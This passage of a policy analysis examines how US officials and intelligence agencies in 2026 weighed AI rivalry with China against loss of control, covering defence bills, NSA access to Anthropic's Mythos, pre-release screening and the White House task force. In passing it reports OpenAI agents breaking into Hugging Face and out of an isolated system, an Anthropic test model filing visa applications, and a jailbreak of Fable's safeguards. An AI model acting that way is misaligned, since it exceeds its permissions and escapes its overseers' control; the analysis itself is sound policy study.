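With Honor, a group that supports veterans in politics, wanted Congress to go further in the next defence act. Its *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) proposed requiring the Pentagon's annual report on China's military to assess Chinese progress toward AGI, and requiring the chief digital and AI officer to address threats from AGI.

In June, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina filed a much longer proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon, which would:

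- define several tiers of AGI by the abilities that matter most for national security, such as weapons design, strategic deception and AI research;
- run war games in which AGI causes a crisis, and write plans for responding;
- consider whether the department should build AGI itself, in a single secure project;
- set minimum qualifications for the staff who work on AGI.

Unlike Section 1535, the amendment defines AGI. It describes AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including "self-improvement". It would also require courses for generals and admirals on the difficulty of controlling AI. Harrigan was evidently thinking about loss of control as well as China, although he gave China far more space. Filing an amendment only proposes it, so this is evidence of his views and not of the House's.

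The Senate Armed Services Committee seems to have other priorities in its bill. The AI section of the committee's summary does not mention AGI, though a summary can leave things out. The bill would put the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons into law, create a central record of AI incidents, set security standards for AI agents and help the armed forces to use agents "at scale and speed". It would also extend the annual report on China's military to 2032, but the summary does not mention AGI as part of that report. These provisions deal with AI that the armed forces already have or will have soon, and several of them would help people to keep control of it.

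The act was not finished in early December 2026. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only the committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Talks on a joint text were still under way in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that legislators were still trying to add limits on chip exports. Until a final act exists, the fiscal 2027 proposals on AGI place no duty on the Pentagon.

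### A strategy that puts speed first

The department's own AI strategy is better evidence of what its leaders want, because they chose its contents. Hegseth issued it as a memorandum in January 2026, three weeks after Section 1535 became law. In it, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes AI's effect on warfare over the next decade as "a race" and tells the armed forces to build on their lead over America's adversaries.

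The intelligence agencies mentioned both rivalry and human control in their threat assessment but never compared the two dangers. The Pentagon may have done so. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If "alignment" has its technical meaning here, the Pentagon decided that being slow was worse than using AI that does not reliably do what people intend. But officials also use "alignment" for agreement between offices, so Hegseth may only have been telling offices to stop waiting for one another.

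Other measures fit the emphasis on speed. The Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said obstacles in testing, contracting and data sharing would now count as "operational risks". He gave Stanley's office 30 days to decide how to measure the speed of AI deployment, and wanted reports at least monthly after that. He also set up a "barrier removal" team in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who also has a role on the White House's AI task force. The team can waive any requirement not set by statute.

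Section 1535 is a statute, so the team cannot waive the requirement to have the committee. It could presumably waive a policy that the committee wrote, unless Congress made that policy law. The team also takes its complaints about delay to the deputy secretary, who is supposed to co-chair the committee and is therefore also responsible for caution about the most advanced AI.

The department has adopted AI quickly. Stanley told the House in May that GenAI.mil, its platform for frontier models, had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. He gave modest examples of their work, such as searching federal law and answering questions about the law of armed conflict. These agents are far from AGI, but the department deployed them before the committee had published any policy on more advanced ones.

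### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon handles the risks of the AI it already uses. The Pentagon calls its approach "Responsible AI", which covers the safety, trustworthiness and ethics of AI systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, found that Stanley's office had supported this work since 2022 but had trouble with collaboration and staffing.

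GAO recommended that the office meet its Responsible AI staffing needs. It also recommended that the office define who does what in the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI problems, and how often the forum meets. These are basic matters for a body that has to settle disagreements between military services. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on related AI issues, which implies that GAO's recommendations alone had not been enough.

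These findings matter for the steering committee, even though none of them concerns AGI, because the committee has no staff of its own and would have to draw on many of the same people. An organisation that had not fully staffed its work on image recognition and office software would have to take on harder questions about AI more capable than any that now exists. Congress did specify how often the committee should meet.

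The audit also gives reason to doubt that the Pentagon must choose between speed and caution. GAO noted that the purpose of Responsible AI was to speed up adoption, since soldiers are quicker to use tools they trust. The January strategy, which came a month before the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, kept the term but changed its emphasis. According to GAO, Responsible AI now includes using models without company restrictions that might limit lawful military uses.

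### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. Two senior Pentagon officials rejected the idea in public.

Stanley did so on 23 September, hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due to arrive for talks with Trump. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Stanley accepted that any new technology has risks but called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. The Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that staying ahead in AI was probably one of the most important tasks for the United States, militarily and economically, and that it must not lose the race. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava relayed his remarks from Politico.

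These replies came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so both men could have known that AI agents sometimes act outside human control. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, argued that the Pentagon was as exposed to a runaway AI as any other organisation. According to Népszava, he said the department could assess risks very effectively but had so far avoided doing so in this case.

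### Is falling behind the larger risk?

The department's case begins with the advantage AI already gives in war. Stanley told Congress that during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, AI tools helped American forces strike about 13,000 targets within weeks. Coordinating targets across the region used to take weeks and now takes hours. An army without such tools would be at a serious disadvantage against one with them. Stanley also cited estimates that the Chinese state had invested $150 billion to $300 billion in the energy and computing power behind AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated federal investment in the United States. If the United States slowed down and China did not, it could lose its lead, and the most capable AI might belong to a government the Pentagon trusts much less than its own.

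An official can accept all of this and still worry about losing control of AI. Someone who expects AGI to be dangerous might think it would be more dangerous under China's control, and want to move quickly for that reason. The two men's remarks show that the Pentagon's leaders are more willing to speak about rivalry than about loss of control, but not that the Pentagon dismisses that risk.

The evidence for the argument mostly concerns present technology. The number of targets struck, a figure from the official who runs the program, measures how much the system was used rather than how accurate it was. It also does not show whether a much more capable AI would obey its commanders. Falling behind harms the United States only if it can keep control of the systems it is racing to build. If it cannot, winning the race could leave it worse off than coming second.

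The phrase "unilateral disarmament" also doesn't describe everything that critics proposed. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development, but he had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international agreement. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that nobody knows how to check whether China is keeping such an agreement. Banks had asked the steering committee to look into that problem, with his question about secret data centres. And if AI companies improved their models more slowly, the armed forces could still keep adopting existing models, which is most of what Stanley's office does.

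The committee's report could show how the department weighs these risks, because the law requires it to cover adoption, adversaries and human override in a single document, part of which must be public. The report is due on 31 January 2027, a few weeks after Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. If the department sends nothing, or little more than the January strategy, the new majority will have eleven months to ask why before the committee's legal authority expires.

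## Intelligence agencies' access to frontier AI models

American officials spent much of 2026 deciding who could use the most capable AI models. Most of these decisions concerned two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable is a version of it with extra safeguards for public use. According to press reports, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, was among the first users of Mythos.

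| Date | Act | Who decided | What it mainly shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A law orders the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI | Congress | Fear of theft and sabotage |
| February 2026 | The Pentagon declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk | The defense secretary | Desire for AI without a company's limits on its use |
| By April 2026 | The NSA uses Mythos | Apparently the NSA | Desire for the capability |
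| 2 June 2026 | An executive order sets up voluntary screening of models before release | The president | Fear of misuse |
| 12 June 2026 | A directive bars foreign nationals from Mythos and Fable | The commerce secretary | Fear of misuse by foreign powers |

Only the use of Mythos looks like an intelligence agency's own choice. Politicians made the other four decisions, so those are better evidence of what the White House, the cabinet and Congress fear than of what the agencies fear.

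### The NSA and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began in January 2026, when Hegseth demanded that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", according to Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and pressed its own suppliers to drop the company too. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase out systems that already relied on it.

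Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that some defence officials thought the refusal proved the military could not count on Anthropic in a crisis. They objected that the company might refuse a request, which is a different problem from an AI system disobeying one.

On 19 April, Axios reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview anyway. It cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said that use was spreading within the department. The NSA did not respond to Axios, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Security Boulevard's headline that the NSA had confirmed the use is therefore wrong. In June, Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) also reported that the NSA was still working with Anthropic, though it may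 have been repeating the earlier story.

What the NSA does with the model is not publicly known. Anthropic had limited access to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for wider release. Most use it to search their own systems for exploitable flaws. The NSA might do the same, since it protects the government's most sensitive networks. But it also breaks into foreign networks, and unknown software flaws are valuable for that.

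Either use shows that the agency wanted the capability enough to take some risk. The six-month phase-out covered existing systems, and Mythos Preview came out in April, so the NSA seems to have adopted a new Anthropic product after the president had told agencies to stop using the old ones. It may have had unannounced permission. Some officials wanted the dispute to end so that they could use Anthropic's tools, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, met the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary two days before the story appeared.

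Axios pointed out that the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while telling a court that they endangered national security. Anthropic had sued, and by 1 July a judge had thrown out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The NSA's behaviour gives some reason to doubt that security officials took the supply-chain label literally.

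### Screening models before release

Mythos also changed White House policy. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes months of reported argument between officials who feared AI-assisted cyberattacks and others who feared regulation. An early draft of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days' access to a new model before release. Trump postponed the signing planned for 21 May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

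The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is the text of that order. It sets up a procedure with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a threshold score.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA, the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.
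3. If the model does reach it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order does not name the CIA or the director of national intelligence, and it gives NIST only a consulting role. NIST's testing unit, CAISI, had signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. It already had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers were therefore showing models to the government before the order, which added a secret threshold and made an intelligence chief responsible for applying it.

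The test concerns only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it was very good at deceiving its developers or could help design a biological virus. The rest of the order has the same focus. It creates a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and aims to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI agents to break into computers, a provision that applies only when a person is responsible for the break-in.

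The order is thus mainly evidence of fear of misuse, as is the Five Eyes warning that followed three weeks later. The screening could also help guard against loss of control, because a model needs some hacking skill to break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But the White House did not give this as a reason for the order. Companies first agreed with the president that their models should not hack "in unintended ways" in the accord of 29 September, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes.

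Screening could also let the government use a model that finds software flaws for up to 30 days before the makers of that software get access to it. The order calls for conditions on confidentiality and use but does not set them, so it is unclear whether the NSA may look for flaws to exploit as well as flaws to report.

Officials finished the details by the 1 August deadline and presented them to companies on 4 August. The companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the White House has no plans to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Outsiders do not know what the threshold is, which models exceed it or who the trusted partners are.

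Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts one reason for the secrecy, that a published test would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives the government's auditors no role, and lets an intelligence agency help choose who gets the most capable models first. Secrecy also makes the NSA's views harder to judge. Its director must now formally assess frontier models, and those assessments would give outsiders the evidence they lack, but all of them may remain classified.

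### Can the agencies block a release?

The order itself does not give the agencies power to block a model's release. Developers can decline to take part, and the section on screening does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Even if the NSA's director decided that a model was too dangerous to release, the developer could legally release it.

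However, that limit applies only to the screening section. The order also says it does not affect agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI complied. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

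A developer that had just seen Anthropic lose access to its own products had good reason to treat a government request as an order. The government can therefore delay a release in practice, but it does so through the Commerce Department and the White House, and there is no public evidence that the NSA has stopped one.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block the release of unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

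### The directive of 12 June 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the directive at 5.21pm on a Friday. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

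The department did not publish the letter, though a US official confirmed to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that Commerce had sent it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, reports that it relied on two powers:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
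- An export regulation allows the department to require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both were hard to justify. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights (the numbers that training produces) or source code. It had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or code, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. A rule about a few hostile countries is also an odd basis for excluding every Canadian. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

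Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific reason. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. CNN's sources said Amazon had reported it. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that would settle the matter. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute had both helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, which gave officials a chance to look for such weaknesses.

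On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

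The terms of the directive fit fear of misuse by foreign powers much better than fear of losing control. An AI system that evaded its operators would be equally dangerous whether its user was American or French, so a rule based on nationality would do little about it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick also justified the withdrawal by citing "diversion risks", the export-law term for goods ending up with the wrong user.

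In his public statement, Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to ensure alignment across the US Government". He was referring to agreement among government offices, not to the alignment problem that worried McCallum, although Fortune (2026) reported the phrase as meaning alignment between Fable and American interests. His wording makes it a little more likely that Hegseth's remark about "imperfect alignment" was also about agreement among offices.

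Some people suspected a political motive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that nobody had explained why Commerce chose Anthropic and no other developer, and that the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The terms of the settlement give this suspicion some support. Anthropic had already been testing its safeguards with the government and monitoring for attacks, so it conceded little new beyond a promise about future models. The danger may have been smaller than the directive implied, or officials may have mainly wanted a say over later releases. The request to OpenAI in the same month is evidence that the government was not acting purely out of hostility to Anthropic.

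The administration issued the directive despite having promised not to burden AI companies. The directive disrupted American customers, led to a lawsuit and contradicted a policy only ten days old. This is good evidence that some senior officials were alarmed about the misuse of Mythos, at least for two weeks. But it is weak evidence about the intelligence agencies, because the Commerce Department issued the directive, even if they advised on it.

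### Guidance against theft and sabotage

Screening and export controls depend on the developer still controlling access to its model. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights could run the model on its own computers, without a licence, and train away its safeguards. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center works partly to prevent such theft.

The centre is older than Mythos. Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* reported its creation under Paul Nakasone, who wanted it to bring together the agency's AI security work, understand threats to the technology, and help defence companies and security agencies obtain safer systems. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that Congress gave the centre a statutory basis only later, so the agency apparently chose to create it.

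In December 2025 Congress added a duty. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), an unofficial copy of the provision, requires the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The director must:

- identify weaknesses in advanced AI that would allow a hostile state to steal or sabotage it;
- identify the parts of the supply chain and of the development process that would help such a state if it got access to them;
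- identify ways to prevent and detect attacks, respond to them and recover afterwards.

A section of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the NSA to publish guidance for AI developers, though it may do so in classified form. The agency can work with companies and researchers who volunteer, and can give them computing power. The section sets no deadline and does not require any developer to follow the guidance, so it takes up some NSA staff time but places no burden on companies. It appears alongside a section that bans the Chinese AI application DeepSeek from intelligence systems, which fits the emphasis on rival states.

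Sabotage is the part of the duty closest to loss of control. If a hostile state secretly altered a model during training, the model might later act against its users' wishes, and they might not be able to tell why. But a human enemy would still be behind it, and the remedy would be ordinary counter-espionage. An earlier House bill on the same subject went a little further. Congress Docket, an unofficial summary, says it covered AI that could match human experts in abilities such as autonomy and self-improvement, though the stated danger was still theft. Section 6601 contains no comparable list of abilities.

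The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) proposes a three-year pilot in which the centre would share threat intelligence with frontier developers. The bill would also require the centre to provide facilities where outside researchers could study AI security and test models before release. The government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose newly discovered software flaws or keep them for spying, and another section would have the NSA review whether that process works for flaws in AI.

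The same bill comes closer to addressing loss of control in its provisions on the agencies' own AI systems. It would fund research into how the agencies' use of AI might accidentally escalate a conflict, and into what might happen when their systems interact with an adversary's. It would also require rules for their use of AI agents. The committee published its report on 5 August, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the report's summary of these sections does not mention the attack.

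### The British arrangement

British intelligence agencies get at least some of their access through a civilian body. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos through the AI Security Institute, which is part of the science ministry. The institute tests models with developers before release, as it did with Fable. GCHQ's chief AI officer recently ran the institute.

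The services presumably wanted Mythos for the same reasons as the NSA, so their access by itself shows only that they wanted the capability and perhaps feared what attackers could do with it. Under the British arrangement, an officer who asks the institute about hacking can easily hear about loss of control too, because the institute also studies whether people can control AI. But the American test, which the NSA's director applies, measures only hacking.

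NIST's unit could play a similar role in the United States, since its staff study how AI agents go wrong. How much the NSA relies on their work is not public. The British arrangement does not guarantee that intelligence officers listen, either. But it means a service could take an interest in loss of control without setting up its own programme, which would leave little evidence for outsiders to find.

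### Is eager use evidence against alarm?

Sceptics can argue that the NSA's use of Mythos shows its experts do not think frontier models might soon escape human control. People usually avoid what frightens them, so experts who held that view would hesitate to run the most capable model available, and would hardly defy their own department to get it.

The argument is weak if the alarm is about misuse, because fear of misuse should make an agency eager to use the model itself. Mythos finds flaws that people have missed, which makes it both dangerous in the wrong hands and useful to a defender. An agency that expected China or a criminal gang to have a similar model within a year would be careless not to use Mythos first to search its own networks for flaws.

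The argument is stronger against alarm about loss of control, but an agency could still hold both views. It might think today's models are manageable and use them to prepare for later ones it considers dangerous. It might also believe that the risk depends on how people deploy a model. Asking Mythos to inspect code on a computer with no outside connection is much safer than letting it act freely across a network, although OpenAI found in July that a supposedly isolated system may have a way out.

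The NSA's access to Mythos could be evidence both that it fears misuse and that it is not alarmed about loss of control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of agencies that fear misuse would seek access, compared with 50% of those that do not. News of the NSA's access would then raise an observer's estimate of the chance that it fears misuse from 20% to about 29%. Suppose also that 60% of agencies alarmed about loss of control would seek access, compared with 90% of the rest. The same news would lower the observer's estimate of the chance that the NSA is alarmed about loss of control from 20% to about 14%.

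A weakness of this reply is that if using a model and refusing to use it are both compatible with alarm, a campaigner can explain away anything an agency does. How an agency uses a model would be better evidence of its view of the risk than whether it uses one. An agency worried about control would probably restrict what the model could reach, pay people to monitor it, and sometimes turn down a more capable model for a more predictable one. None of the reports about the NSA and Mythos describes the conditions under which the agency runs the model.

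## The US task force led by the intelligence director

Trump's June 2026 order on screening AI models before release gave the director of national intelligence no role. On 4 October, Trump put the director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force to coordinate AI work across the federal government. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump called the task force the "Super Intelligence Force".

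The task force's name follows a change of vocabulary that Trump had ordered five days earlier, so it does not by itself show that the American government expects ASI. It is harder to judge whether Clayton's appointment shows that the government now regards AI as one of its gravest security threats.

### The accord and the renaming order

On 29 September, Trump invited nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders to lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. He and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord that day. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories as the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. The companies promised to:

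- put "robust internal controls" on their models and create internal teams to run them;
- hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work;
- set up a committee of the board of directors to review what the internal and external auditors find;
- meet regularly to agree on best practice for the industry.

None of this has legal force. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the agreement as a continuation of self-regulation, though the signatories left open turning the steps into law "over time". Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement, and the job later went to Clayton.

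Hours after the lunch, Trump signed the order that made "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the government's term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text. In the opening section, Trump says that today's frontier systems far exceed what people had in mind when they coined the term "artificial intelligence". But section 3 adopts the existing legal definition of AI. As Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, that covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, which would probably include an email spam filter.

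Readers therefore can't infer from the order whether the government expects ASI. It was partly a response to public opinion. Hindustan Times reported that Trump wanted to improve the image of a technology that many Americans dislike, and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The new vocabulary will mislead anyone who searches American documents for signs of concern about ASI. The intelligence agencies did not use the word "superintelligence" in their March threat assessment. If the next edition uses "Super Intelligence" often, the order will be enough to explain it. The term's meaning could still change, because Trump gave his science adviser until 28 November to propose a new legal definition based on the capabilities praised in the order's opening section. The term would not mean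 anything narrower than AI unless Congress passed that definition or Trump issued another order.

### Members and committees

Trump told the task force to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans. The task force reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. He named four leaders, who held their first official meeting on 15 October. The next day, on the business channel CNBC, Clayton described the division of work, and CNA summarised his remarks.

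| Official | Usual post | Job in the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chairs it, and leads a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Leads the committee on reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce | Leads the committee on critical infrastructure |
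| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition | Leads the committee on law enforcement and responsibility |

Michael's two jobs have competing aims. His Pentagon office includes the "barrier removal" team, which waives rules that slow the adoption of AI, while on the task force he has to design the system for companies to warn the government when something has gone wrong.

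Press accounts differ on what the task force's 120-day period means. The British newspaper Eastern Eye expected a report on AI's risks and opportunities within that time. CNA's summary of the White House account of the first meeting says the task force "formally established the group for 120 days", so the task force itself might end after that period. The period ends about 1 February 2027 if it began with Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if it began with the first meeting. The later date seems more likely, because Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter at that meeting.

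### The risk study and the warning system

The White House published an account of the first meeting. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the task force agreed to ask the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Semafor's description of the first two subjects also includes critical infrastructure and "dual-use applications", which have civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones. David Sacks will lead the study.

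"Model control" is the part most relevant to loss of control, but the White House did not define it. It might mean keeping a model within the limits its developer has set, or controlling who can use or copy it. "Accountability" concerns who is responsible when a model does damage. The White House listed the subject separately from cybersecurity and biosecurity, which already cover the most familiar kinds of misuse, so it probably had in mind at least some cases in which the model itself misbehaves.

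The task force's first case was of that kind. It concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That week the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". This warning was stronger than anything the American intelligence agencies had published about AI. However, the leaders were criticising how companies respond to incidents, and did not say how likely or serious they expected future incidents to be.

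Michael's committee is to develop ways for laboratories to give the government early warnings and regular notifications of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Jailbreaks are a form of misuse, but breaches and hacks could be carried out by criminals or by the AI itself, as at Hugging Face.

Faster notification would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because the harmful delay came before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A warning system would help in such a case only if companies had to look for early signs of trouble and report strange behaviour before they fully understood it. They might then send the government many false alarms, and someone on Michael's committee would need the technical knowledge to sort through them.

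The study may show more than the announcements do about how seriously the White House takes each risk, because it will have to describe the dangers and perhaps compare them. But it will be weak evidence of what the intelligence agencies think. Although an intelligence chief chairs the task force, it gave the study to the president's science advisers and not to the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the threat assessment.

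### Clayton's account of the risks

On CNBC, Clayton talked mostly about foreign rivals. Frudd reported in The Epoch Times that Clayton called commercial and state-sponsored espionage a reality that companies and the government "need to be wary of". He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries with significant technical ability and said the United States had to stay ahead of them. He also said AI "amplifies" existing cyberattack risks, and that the government was working to harden the systems behind water, electricity and national defence.

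On 13 October, prosecutors and company officials said that a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI was under arrest on allegations of hiding a recording device in an office used for confidential meetings. Clayton said the incident underscored "why winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". That is an odd lesson to draw, because the case, if the allegations are true, shows that OpenAI needs better security whether or not it is winning. Frudd's account does not connect the engineer with any government.

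A report that Anthropic published in September provides better evidence for Clayton's concern about hostile states. According to Frudd, the company found that Iran's government had used its models to track and target US Navy ships in the Middle East, and that a Chinese-linked operation had used Claude to find Uyghurs and try to recruit them as spies. Both cases combine misuse of AI with rivalry between states, which is the kind of threat an intelligence director knows best.

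Clayton's list only partly matches the subjects of the study. Both include cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Press accounts of the interview do not mention biological weapons or AI acting on its own, although he had agreed the day before to commission a study of biosecurity and model control. He stressed espionage and America's lead most, but neither is a named subject of the study.

This does not show that Clayton dismisses loss of control. CNBC asked him about espionage three days after the arrest became public, so the interviewer partly chose the subject. He also works for a president who, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), does not share the fear that AI could escape human control. But Gabbard worked for the same president in March, when she told Congress that machines might act autonomously against American interests. By the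 time Clayton spoke, AI agents had done something close to that over the summer, but he did not repeat her warning and spoke as if the danger came from other countries.

### November and December 2026

On 5 November, the Justice Department set up its own group to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the group will protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal organisations and people or companies that commit fraud, all of which are human threats. Clayton's remit has a similar emphasis. Mint's opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes it as including plans for responding to "SI-enabled threats", which most naturally describes people who use AI to do harm.

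On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies that had signed the accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies will have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

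The controls are meant to monitor the "alignment of models" in critical areas and to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". When Hegseth and Lutnick used the word "alignment" earlier in the year, they may only have meant agreement among government offices. Here it clearly refers to how the models behave. The White House was describing a problem like the one at Hugging Face, and it had persuaded companies to accept dates for dealing with it. This is the best evidence in the task force's record that the administration takes some form of loss of control seriously. The wording is a much better fit for a stray agent that people can still stop than for the severe end of researchers' scales.

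At the meeting, the government also repeated its judgement that AI companies' recent discoveries relevant to cryptography, the codes that protect data, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials had rarely said anything so definite about AI in public, and here they were playing down a danger. They may have wanted to prevent panic about the security of banks and private messages, but they would also have had to answer for the statement if it soon proved wrong.

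### The channel with China

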